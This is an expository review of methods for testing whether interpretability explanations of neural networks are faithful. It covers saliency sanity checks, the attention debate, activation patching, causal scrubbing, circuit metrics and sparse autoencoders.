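Attributions for images usually appear as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels with the highest scores. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard program that traces outlines in an image. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output, even though an edge detector doesn't use the network at all and so cannot explain it.

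In their main test, Adebayo and colleagues computed a saliency map for a trained network, then replaced the network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from output to input, and recomputed the map at each step. If the map reflects what the network learned, it should change. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They give the example of assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If the explanation is the same as it was with the correct diagnoses, it does not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

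Guided Backprop and a related method, Guided GradCAM, gave almost the same maps no matter how many layers were randomized. Gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which draws a coarser map from one of the network's later layers. Whether Integrated Gradients passed depended on how one compared the maps. In its maps, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, were scrambled almost at once.

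An earlier version of Adebayo and colleagues' paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, had reported that explanations from random and trained networks were similar. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied that, for Integrated Gradients, this result came from ignoring the signs of the scores and counting pixels that score zero in any network. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's gradients by the pixel's difference from black, so a black pixel always scores zero. Nearly 80% of a typical image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is black, and two maps that share so many zeros correlate strongly even if the rest is random. Without the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4, the same as for one image multiplied by two sets of random numbers. With the signs restored, it fell to zero. Sundararajan and Taly concluded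 only that the experiment hadn't shown Integrated Gradients to be untrustworthy. Adebayo and colleagues' later paper reports correlations both with and without signs.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) attributed the similarity between maps for trained and random networks to the test images. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a correct map for the trained network would highlight the digit, and a map for a random network may well do the same even if the method works. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. For instance, they added a rectangle or circle to some of the digits and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the added shape. Guided Backprop passed, since it highlighted the right object each time and its maps looked clearly different for a random network. Plain gradients also passed,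 which led Yona and Greenfeld to suspect that the test is too weak to choose between methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two faults in using the test to rank methods. First, it favours noisy methods, including gradients, because random dots produce very dissimilar maps. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation, yet the test counts this similarity against the method. Binder and colleagues also ran a kind of deletion test, covering patches of the image with a blurred copy. Guided Backprop substantially outperformed gradients, the reverse of the order in Adebayo and colleagues' test.

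| Method | Randomising the weights | ROAR | Covering patches, no retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Passes | No better than random overall | Worse than Guided Backprop |
| Guided Backprop | Fails on standard images, passes on Yona and Greenfeld's tasks | No better than random overall | Better than the other two |
| Integrated Gradients | Passes if the comparison keeps the signs | No better than random overall | Worse than Guided Backprop |

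None of the critics defends a method whose explanations don't depend on the model. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of the field, describes sensitivity to the weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. Even as a necessary condition, it has to be tested with care, since a method can fail on one set of images and pass on another. The test has nevertheless become standard. A recent checklist for attribution studies, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), calls for the result of at least one of Adebayo and colleagues' two tests, along with a measure of faithfulness and a measure of stability. Practice is looser than the checklist. In *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and found that 38.2% relied on sanity checks of some kind,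 while 23.5% either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

### The dispute over attention

Text classifiers of the late 2010s often seemed to have a built-in explanation. A recurrent network, which reads a text in order, produced a list of numbers for each word. An attention layer then gave the words weights that added up to 1, and the classifier based its answer on the weighted average of these lists. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heat map over the text and treated the heavily weighted words as the reasons for the answer.

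Jain and Wallace (2019) disputed this in *Attention is not Explanation* on two grounds, which Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) summarized in *Attention is not not Explanation* before responding. First, attention weights correlated only weakly with two other measures of importance, gradients and the effect of leaving out one word at a time, although those two correlated well with each other. Second, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights in trained networks, either by shuffling them or by searching for weights as different as possible that left the output almost the same. They found such weights easily. They argued that if very different sets of weights can produce the same answer, none of them can be a faithful explanation of it.

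Wiegreffe and Pinter found the first experiment convincing but not the second. A network's attention weights come from parameters trained jointly with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights separately for each text, so they never showed that any trained network would produce them. The search was also too easy, because the film reviews average 179 tokens and the classifier reduces each one to a single number, which many different weightings can reproduce. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought attention could offer *an* explanation without being the only one.

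They proposed several tests of their own. The simplest gives every word the same attention weight. On a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts, this lowered the F1 score only from 0.942 to 0.934, so attention contributed little there and the task could not be used to settle the question. On a task of predicting diabetes from hospital records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Another test passes the attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from an adversarial network, which was trained to give similar answers to the original network while attending to different words. So the original weights carry information about which words matter. But on records of anaemia patients, the adversarial weights did just as well as the originals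 (0.932 against 0.931). Wiegreffe and Pinter were also able to train such adversarial networks, although these networks' heat maps were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found.

Neither side's main experiment quite establishes whether the attention weights are a faithful explanation. Jain and Wallace showed that other weights would have given the same answer, but the network still used the weights it had. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights help a different classifier, which makes the highly weighted words informative about the task but doesn't prove that the first network relied on them. Reading the weights as scores for words is also a problem because, as Madsen and colleagues explain, the recurrent network can mix or move information between positions before it reaches the attention layer. A high weight on "Posting" may really be a weight on information carried over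 from "Host".

Deletion tests checked explanations more directly. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith removed words in order of importance and counted how soon the decision flipped. Attention weights alone predicted these flips less well than attention weights combined with their gradients. *Order in the Court* (2021) recounts that Bastings and Filippova asked in 2020 why anyone was worrying about the faithfulness of attention when methods designed to measure importance already existed.

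### Three assumptions and a graded standard

By 2020 researchers were testing faithfulness in many ways without a shared definition. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests:

1. **The model assumption.** Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. This underlies the fidelity scores of the 1990s and Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial networks.
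2. **The prediction assumption.** A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. This underlies Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights, and also tests that alter the input slightly and expect the explanation to stay the same.
3. **The linearity assumption.** Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Deletion tests depend on this.

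Jacovi and Goldberg did not endorse the assumptions, and the newsgroup example breaks at least two of them. The earlier rule gave the same answers as the network for a different reason, since it looked for "Host" while the network relied on "Posting". If a network accepts either word, its answer changes only when both are deleted, so the words' contributions are not independent.

Jacovi and Goldberg also noticed that researchers mostly used the tests to prove methods unfaithful by finding a counterexample, and they thought this was unproductive. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information, and on some inputs it must differ from what the model does. Every method will therefore fail if someone looks hard enough for such an input. Jacovi and Goldberg called strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and proposed measuring degrees of faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful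 enough for one model and task, such as classifying film reviews, but not for question answering. It might also be faithful for some kinds of input, which would let a researcher say how far to trust the explanation of a particular decision. They left the formula for such a measure to others. Without one, the claim that a method is "faithful enough" is hard to refute, whereas a single counterexample can refute a claim of strict faithfulness.

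They were stricter about keeping human judgement out. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust answers with silly explanations, even though the highlighted tokens had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jin and colleagues' proposal to make explanations plausible for right answers and odd for wrong ones would help people in the same way, so their better decisions would not be evidence of faithfulness either.

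### Random models as a control for newer methods

Later work on sparse autoencoders also compared trained models with random ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained these autoencoders on language models with random weights. Automated descriptions of the resulting features scored about as well as descriptions of features from trained models.

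A random language model has learned nothing, so a good description score can't by itself show that a feature is part of what a model learned. One likely reason a random model's features score well is that text has structure of its own. Even a random network produces similar activations each time the same word appears, and a feature that detects one word is easy to describe. The features of trained models may still be valuable, since they may differ from those of random models in ways the score doesn't measure, for example by representing more abstract ideas.

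In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) generalise this complaint. The title refers to a neuroscience experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. An analysis that did not correct for the huge number of measurements found apparent brain activity. Méloux and colleagues argue that attribution methods, probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can likewise produce convincing explanations of random networks. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, by testing it against a stated alternative and reporting its uncertainty.

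Comparison with a random network is a weak test, though. Passing it shows that a method responds to training, which an edge detector does not, but a method that responds to training can still give false explanations. Yona and Greenfeld's point also applies, since the correct explanation for a random network is sometimes the same as for a trained one.

### Why the measures disagree

Even with good controls, different measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a post contains "Posting", "Host" and "doubt". Either of the two header words is enough for the newsgroup network to predict "atheist", and "doubt" raises the probability of that label a little further, to 0.92.

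| Marked word | Probability after deleting it | Probability from it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Posting" | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| "doubt" | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.37 |

"Doubt" scores higher than "Posting" on comprehensiveness, because the network can still rely on "Host" when "Posting" is removed. On sufficiency, "Posting" scores higher, because the network reaches most of its original prediction score from that word alone.

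Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can happen between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, infidelity:

infidelity = the average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here I is a random change to the input x, s is the model's score for its answer, and φ is the list of attribution scores. The product φ·I is the change in s that the attributions predict, and the term in square brackets is the actual change. Lower infidelity is better. Infidelity depends on the sizes of the attributions, while the other two measures depend only on which words the explanation marks.

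Shanklin and colleagues break eight such measures down into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They conclude that the measures share one idea of faithfulness, that a claim about the model should match its behaviour, but differ in what they take an explanation to claim. Highlighting "Posting" could mean that the network needed the word or that the word was enough. The highlight doesn't show which, so a researcher has to choose based on the explanation's purpose. A forum owner who plans to delete the offending words from the training data needs to find all of them, so comprehensiveness is the relevant measure. Someone who only wants to show that one irrelevant word can produce a confident answer needs to measure sufficiency.

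Shanklin and colleagues use the example of the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, giving the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing these reasons when a complex model makes the decision. It compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve, divides the difference in score among factors such as credit history, and names the factors with the largest shares. The reasons depend on the choice of reference. Official guidance allows, for example, comparison with applicants at or just above the passing score or with all applicants, and low income could be a leading reason under one comparison but not the other. Shanklin and colleagues find that the legal setting supports some of the choices in the Wells Fargo procedure and leaves others open.

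This is a more useful answer than Jacovi and Goldberg's call for degrees of faithfulness, because a researcher who uses it knows what to specify before measuring. Unfamiliar inputs can still distort a well-chosen measure. The answer also covers only tests that leave the model unchanged, which excludes ROAR. Like the fidelity scores of the 1990s, all eight measures use only the model's outputs, here on the original and altered inputs. A researcher has to intervene on the internal activations to tell apart two networks that reach the same outputs in different ways.

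## Testing circuits by intervening inside the model

A circuit is a claim about what happens between a network's input and its output, so proposing one requires evidence from inside the network. The earliest circuit researchers gathered several kinds of evidence about single neurons and left readers to judge whether it was enough. From 2022, researchers relied more on a direct test, in which they replace activations inside the model and check whether its behaviour changes as the circuit predicts.

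### Converging evidence about curve detectors

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, opened a series of articles on circuits in the online journal *Distill*. They studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and claimed that some neurons in an early layer detect curves, each at its own orientation. They gave seven arguments:

1. When a program adjusts an image to activate the neuron as much as possible, the image fills with curves.
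2. The photographs that activate the neuron most contain curves at the expected orientation.
3. Artificial pictures of curves activate it only near that orientation, and straight lines or sharp corners don't activate it strongly.
4. As the researchers rotate a photograph, the neuron gradually stops responding and the detector for the next orientation starts.
5. The weights leading into the neuron amount to a method for detecting curves, with positive connections from simpler curve detectors at each point along the curve.
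6. The later neurons that use its output detect things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
7. Researchers can set the weights of a new network by hand, following their own account, and get neurons that behave much like the originals.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared handmade neurons with the real ones on artificial curves and found that they responded similarly across a range of sizes and orientations.

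The artificial pictures guard against a problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues later found in BERT: the pattern in a neuron's top examples depended on which collection of texts they came from. The arguments from the weights are even harder to explain as coincidence. But Olah and colleagues conceded that a neuron might have a rare second trigger, and they did not understand the role of many smaller weights. They also gave no rule for how many arguments are enough. They thought their evidence met the standards of neuroscience, and observed that interpretability researchers had not agreed on standards for their own field, since some wanted benchmarks and others wanted user studies.

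Olah and colleagues proposed treating claims about circuits as natural science treats its claims, as statements that an experiment can refute. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change. This is harder when a neuron has several unrelated triggers. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two neurons with five triggers each are connected, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections between their triggers.

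### Activation patching

Editing weights changes the model for every input. Activation patching changes only a chosen activation during a single run. Suppose a researcher suspects that one unit in the newsgroup network carries the information that a post contains "Posting". The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on a post containing "Posting" and record the output, say a probability of 0.92 for "atheist".
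2. Run it on a corrupted copy of the post, with "Writing" in place of "Posting", and store the activations. Say the probability is now 0.35.
3. Run it on the original post again, but overwrite the unit's activation with the stored one. The later layers compute as usual from there.
4. Compare the outputs. If the probability falls to about 0.35, the network was relying on that unit to tell the two posts apart. If it stays at 0.92, the network either doesn't use the unit or has another route to the same answer.

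The researcher can also run the test in reverse, inserting the unit's activation from the original post into a run on the corrupted one. If the probability rises to 0.92, the unit is enough to restore the answer. The two tests can disagree if the network has another route to the answer. Removing the unit may then change nothing, even though inserting its activation restores the answer completely.

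Deleting words or pixels can create inputs unlike those the network was trained on. Patching reduces this problem by inserting an activation that the network produced itself, but it can still create unfamiliar combinations because the other activations come from a different input.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used a more precise form of patching on GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. An attention head copies information from one position in the text to another. The researchers studied how the model continues a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of 100,000 examples.

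They worked back from the output, patching individual paths between components, and found a circuit of 26 heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others steer attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name to the output.

To test the circuit, they used mean ablation, replacing the activation of every head outside it with that head's average over a set of reference sentences. These sentences had the same structure but three unrelated names, so the average still carries the information that a name comes next, but not which name.

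They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. Let F be the average logit difference, M the whole model, C the circuit, K a set of heads in the circuit and v a single head. The three criteria use these quantities:

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

incompleteness for K = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

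minimality score for v = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

*Faithfulness* requires the circuit to perform about as well as the whole model. The model's score, F(M), was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The circuit scored 0.46 lower, keeping 87% of the model's performance. This criterion is narrower than faithfulness as defined at the start of this report, since a circuit could match the model's performance without containing everything the model uses.

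*Completeness* addresses that weakness. Suppose the newsgroup network has one route for "Posting" and another for "Host", and either is enough for it to answer "atheist". A circuit containing only the "Posting" route is faithful on posts with both words. But if the researcher removes that route from both the circuit and the network, the circuit has nothing left, while the network still answers correctly through "Host". This difference produces a large incompleteness score, which reveals the missing route. GPT-2 small has such spare routes. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over.

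A complete circuit must have a small score for every subset K of its heads. A circuit with 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them. The scores were small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst sets, they found scores of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference, so the circuit failed its hardest test. They could not interpret most of the sets that made it fail.

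*Minimality* requires every head in the circuit to contribute something. For each head v, the researchers must find at least one set K for which v's score is high. Every head changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a lenient threshold.

Wang and colleagues also tested a cruder circuit with fewer kinds of heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so it was better by that measure. But when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, they found that the cruder circuit was incomplete. When they searched for the sets whose removal gave the worst results, both circuits did about equally badly.

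The explanation did lead to a successful prediction. If the model finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, repeating both names should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding a sentence about John instead gave 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found this trick without the circuit. The circuit also leaves out the model's MLP blocks, which process each position separately. They kept these blocks running, and the model could not do the task when they switched off every MLP block after the one in the first layer.

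### Causal scrubbing

A circuit can contain the right heads even if the researcher's explanation of what each one does is wrong. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests that explanation too. The researcher first draws the hypothesis as a diagram of simple steps and matches each step to a part of the network. A program then swaps every activation that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is true.

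For the newsgroup network, the hypothesis might be that one unit represents whether a post contains "Posting", and that nothing else matters to the output. To process a post containing that word, the program takes the unit's activation from another random post that contains it, and takes the activations that supposedly don't matter from any post. It then works back through the earlier layers in the same way, so the final output may combine activations from dozens of posts. The network should perform as well as before if the hypothesis is right, but worse if it also relies on "Host", because the swaps destroy that information.

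The usual score is the percentage of performance recovered:

score = 100 × (L(shuffled) − L(scrubbed)) / (L(shuffled) − L(model))

L is the loss, a measure of error. L(model) is the loss of the untouched model, L(scrubbed) is the loss after the swaps, and L(shuffled) is the loss when the model's outputs are randomly paired with the correct answers. A score of 100% means that the swaps left the average loss unchanged. *Causal Scrubbing* cautions in its appendix that the score can be negative or exceed 100%, and is not very meaningful as a fraction.

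Redwood Research applied the test to a small model that checks whether parentheses are balanced. A hypothesis about which heads matter, plus an account of how some of them work, scored 88%. Adding an account of the remaining head lowered the score to 72%. More specific hypotheses allow more swaps, so they have more chances to fail.

The second test concerned induction heads, which help a language model continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier and the text reaches "A" again, they predict "B". The simple version of this account recovered only 35% of performance in a two-layer model, so it missed most of what made the mechanism work. The score rose to 86% after the researchers let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and added several other routes for information.

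A hypothesis can pass the test and still be wrong. Like the fidelity scores of the 1990s, the test cannot distinguish a detector of "Posting" from a detector of "Host" if the two words always occur together. Errors can also cancel out. Some heads in GPT-2 small make the right name less likely, and a hypothesis that omits both these heads and some helpful ones may score better than it should.

Few researchers adopted causal scrubbing. In a comment some months after publication, one of its authors admitted not knowing what the scores meant, or how low a score could be before an explanation became useless. Buck Shlegeris, an author of the method, later said it had attracted little interest because it is annoying to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and researchers in the field care little about checking faithfulness. Shlegeris thought the explanations really were bad. The results helped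 persuade Redwood Research to give up interpretability research within months, and Shlegeris came to think that researchers should judge such methods by how well they perform on tasks outside interpretability. Another commenter replied that the method had worked decently on toy models, and that an explanation of a small network doing modular arithmetic had held up well. That suggests a good explanation can pass the test, which makes it harder to blame the test for the low scores on language models.

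### One circuit, many scores

The scores also depend on how researchers switch components off. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. Researchers can replace a component's whole output or only its connection to one other component, at every position in the text or only at some. They also choose a replacement value, usually zero, an average (mean ablation) or the activation from another input (resample ablation).

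A small invented example shows why the replacement value matters. Suppose the newsgroup network computes its score for "atheist" as

score = 2h + 2 × min(u, 1)

where h is the activation of the header unit and u the activation of a unit that responds to the length of the post. The network ignores any part of u above 1. For a certain post, h and u are both 1, so the score is 4. In the reference posts, u is 0 half the time and 2 half the time. A researcher proposes a circuit containing only the header unit, and therefore has to replace u.

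| Replacement for u | Score | Share of the original score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 + 0 = 2 | 50% |
| The value from a random reference post, 0 or 2 | 2 or 4, on average 3 | 75% |
| The average over the reference posts, 1 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 100% |

The circuit is the same in every row. Mean ablation makes it look perfect because the average happens to be a value that works well for the network, even though no reference post produces that value.

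Miller and colleagues found shifts like these when they retested the circuit from GPT-2 small. Resample ablation and replacing activations at every position both gave lower scores than the mean ablation behind the original 87%. Replacing connections instead of whole outputs gave substantially higher scores. The version of the test closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis gave a median score well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

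The score also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 90%, but averaging the two percentages, 75% and 150%, gives 112.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which gave the lower score for their circuit too. Scores for individual sentences varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit that matches the model on average may therefore describe its behavior poorly in many individual cases.

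Miller and colleagues don't recommend one ablation for every purpose, because each tests the circuit on a different task. With zero ablation, the circuit must include whatever carries the information that a name should come next. Mean ablation leaves that information in place, so the circuit only has to determine which name. In toy models built with known circuits, three automatic search methods appeared to make mistakes when the reference circuit was based on zero ablation, but recovered the circuit perfectly when it was based on resampling. As with the deletion tests that Shanklin and colleagues analysed, researchers have to decide what they are claiming before they can test it.

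### Several explanations for one network

A fixed procedure can still give more than one answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively for circuits, and they did so in two ways.

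The researchers first searched for every part of the network that gives the right answers on its own, and found 85 such circuits. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 readings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

The researchers also started from two known algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could correspond to their steps. A match counted only if changing the neurons always affected the output in the same way as changing the corresponding step. The share of interventions where the two effects agree is called interchange-intervention accuracy, so a match required 100%. Both algorithms had matches that met this standard, 159 in total.

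The number of circuit readings grew with the size of the network. In a wider set of experiments on logic gates, the median rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four tasks.

Some of the 85 circuits might fail Wang and colleagues' other criteria, since Méloux and colleagues required only that a circuit give correct answers. If a network has two routes to the answer, each counts as a circuit, but a completeness test would reject both as partial. The 159 matches are more troubling because all of them scored perfectly on a test that intervenes on the network. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one.

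Méloux and colleagues accept that having several explanations that fit equally well may not matter if the purpose is to predict or control the model. An engineer who wants to stop the newsgroup network from using "Posting" needs only an explanation that leads to the right edit, even if others would too. It matters more to someone who wants to rule something out, because finding a harmless explanation that fits a model's behaviour does not show that no harmful one fits equally well.

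Results on tiny networks may not carry over to language models, which are far larger and learn many tasks at once. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) investigates this in pretrained language models from three families by testing every subset of a group of neurons supposedly responsible for a behaviour. It also cites work by Chen and colleagues, who found circuits for the same task that differed in structure but were all sparse and faithful.

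A step in an algorithm rarely corresponds to a single neuron, so researchers who match algorithms to networks use a mathematical map to translate between activations and steps. Most use linear maps, which treat each step as one or a few directions in the space of activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) exposed a further problem with this method by proving that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map can be as complicated as one likes.

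A powerful enough map can carry out the algorithm itself. As long as different inputs produce different activations, the map can work out the input, calculate the algorithm's next step and choose activations that lead to the required output. Sutter and colleagues matched language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, to an algorithm for the "Mary and John" task with 100% interchange-intervention accuracy. As with the random networks that earlier researchers used as controls, a perfect score is little evidence that a trained model implements the algorithm unless an untrained model would fail the same test.

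Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids this result, but only makes sense if models store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points to small networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, but reports that nobody had found a non-linear example with a demonstrated causal role in a pretrained large language model. The restriction is therefore reasonable for these larger models for now, though a researcher who relies on it could miss information stored non-linearly.

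### A shared benchmark and sparser models

By 2025 there were many methods for finding circuits and little agreement on how to compare them. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four tasks and five models and has two tracks. One track scores methods for finding the components and connections that matter most for a task. The other scores methods for locating a particular variable of an algorithm in a model's activations.

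In the circuit track, the best methods estimated each component's effect on the output or learned which components to switch off. In the variable track, the best method was distributed alignment search, which learns a linear map from examples of the target variable. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. Distributed alignment search has an advantage over autoencoders, which learn their features without such examples, but neurons do not have that advantage.

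*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark. Entrants submitted circuits of several sizes, and the organisers scored them by the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. This prevents a method from looking good just because its designers picked a favourable size. Combining several methods worked well for circuits, and entrants made substantial gains on variables by using non-linear methods. Given Sutter and colleagues' result, such gains need to be checked on untrained models, because a more flexible map can score higher without revealing more about the model.

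In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers tried to make circuits simpler by forcing most of a language model's weights to be zero during training, so that each component had few connections. They then removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance on simple tasks. The remaining circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar pretraining loss.

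The researchers found that each circuit could do its task alone, and that performance dropped severely when they ablated only the circuit and left the rest of the model running. This ablation is the completeness test with K set to the entire circuit. A model with a full backup route would have lost no performance, and GPT-2 small lost little when its name movers were ablated. The result is therefore stronger evidence than faithfulness alone, although it covers only one of the many subsets that completeness requires testing.

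*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extended the work to single weights and found that people can explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero ones, a far higher fraction than in an ordinary model. But these models are specially trained, and an explanation of one doesn't automatically apply to the models people use. The OpenAI researchers also trained sparse models jointly with an existing ordinary model, using linear maps to translate between their activations. A circuit in the sparse model could then help explain the ordinary one, provided the translation is accurate for the behaviour being studied.

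### Estimating performance without sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment, has proposed that explaining why a model does well means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights instead of running it on examples. This criterion does not depend on circuits or ablations. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of tiny trained models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC released it during a debate over how ambitious interpretability should be, in which Leo Gao of OpenAI argued for aiming at full understanding.

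ARC compares an explanation's estimate of a model's accuracy with one from random sampling. For a model that is right 95.3% of the time, running 1,000 random inputs estimates that accuracy with a typical error of about 0.7 percentage points. An explanation passes if its estimate is at least as close for the same amount of computation. One estimate could be close by luck, so ARC averages the squared error over many slightly altered versions of the model.

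ARC's main examples are models that find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

| Model | Accuracy | ARC's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 parameters, lists of 2 numbers | Wrong about once in 13,000 cases | Far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 parameters, lists of 3 numbers | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 parameters, lists of 10 numbers | 95.3% | None that matches sampling |

In the smallest model, ARC showed that errors occur only when the two numbers are almost equal, and calculated the size of that region of inputs from the weights. The result was very close to the measured error rate, and sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to match its accuracy.

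ARC also has a stricter test for full understanding, which it calls surprise accounting. Each yes-or-no fact that has to be checked in the weights adds one bit to an explanation's total, and more precise facts add more. Anything still surprising about the model's accuracy also adds to the total. The explanation is complete if the total is no larger than the bits of optimisation that went into choosing the model. For the smallest model the total was about 40 bits, which ARC thought plausibly met the standard. The rule excludes explanations that go through every case, because in a deep network they would take more bits than the weights themselves.

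The 432-parameter model shows how much stricter this standard is than earlier ones. ARC found neurons that track the largest number so far, and others that track the largest number with one position left out. Its researchers used this idea to build a larger model by hand, which was right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained model. Olah and colleagues had used a handmade version as one of their seven arguments for the curve detectors, but ARC considers its own explanation incomplete because it doesn't cover most of the trained model's neurons and can't predict the model's accuracy.

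This criterion bears directly on safety. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million, a test on 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of missing it. A good estimate from the weights could reveal the risk without anyone finding such an input. ARC lists estimating low probabilities as an application. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director describes the larger aim as using mechanistic explanations to detect and address misalignment. The method need not produce anything a person can understand, and ARC doubts whether "interpretability" is the right word for it.

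*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports estimates that outperform sampling for simple networks with random weights and very wide layers. The problem remains open for trained networks, whose weights contain structure that random weights lack. Finding that structure will probably require a record of how training produced the weights.

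## Sparse autoencoders judged by reconstruction scores and by useful tasks

Circuit researchers usually start from one behaviour and explain it with parts the model already has, such as attention heads. Researchers hoped to use sparse autoencoders more generally, to list everything a model represents at a given point in its computation, in units simple enough to name. Nobody has a correct list to check the result against, so in 2023 and 2024 researchers mostly judged autoencoders by how closely they rebuilt the model's activations from a few features. In 2025 several teams tested them on practical tasks, and simpler methods usually did better.

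### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of a few thousand numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, small network that researchers train on those lists. Its encoder turns a list x into a much longer list h, with one activation for each feature. Its decoder has a fixed direction for every feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's activation and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, x̂. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write the basic version as

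h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights (W_E and W_D) and the constants (b_E and b_D) to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the feature activations and multiplies the total by λ, a number the researchers choose. This penalty pushes most activations to zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer features active.

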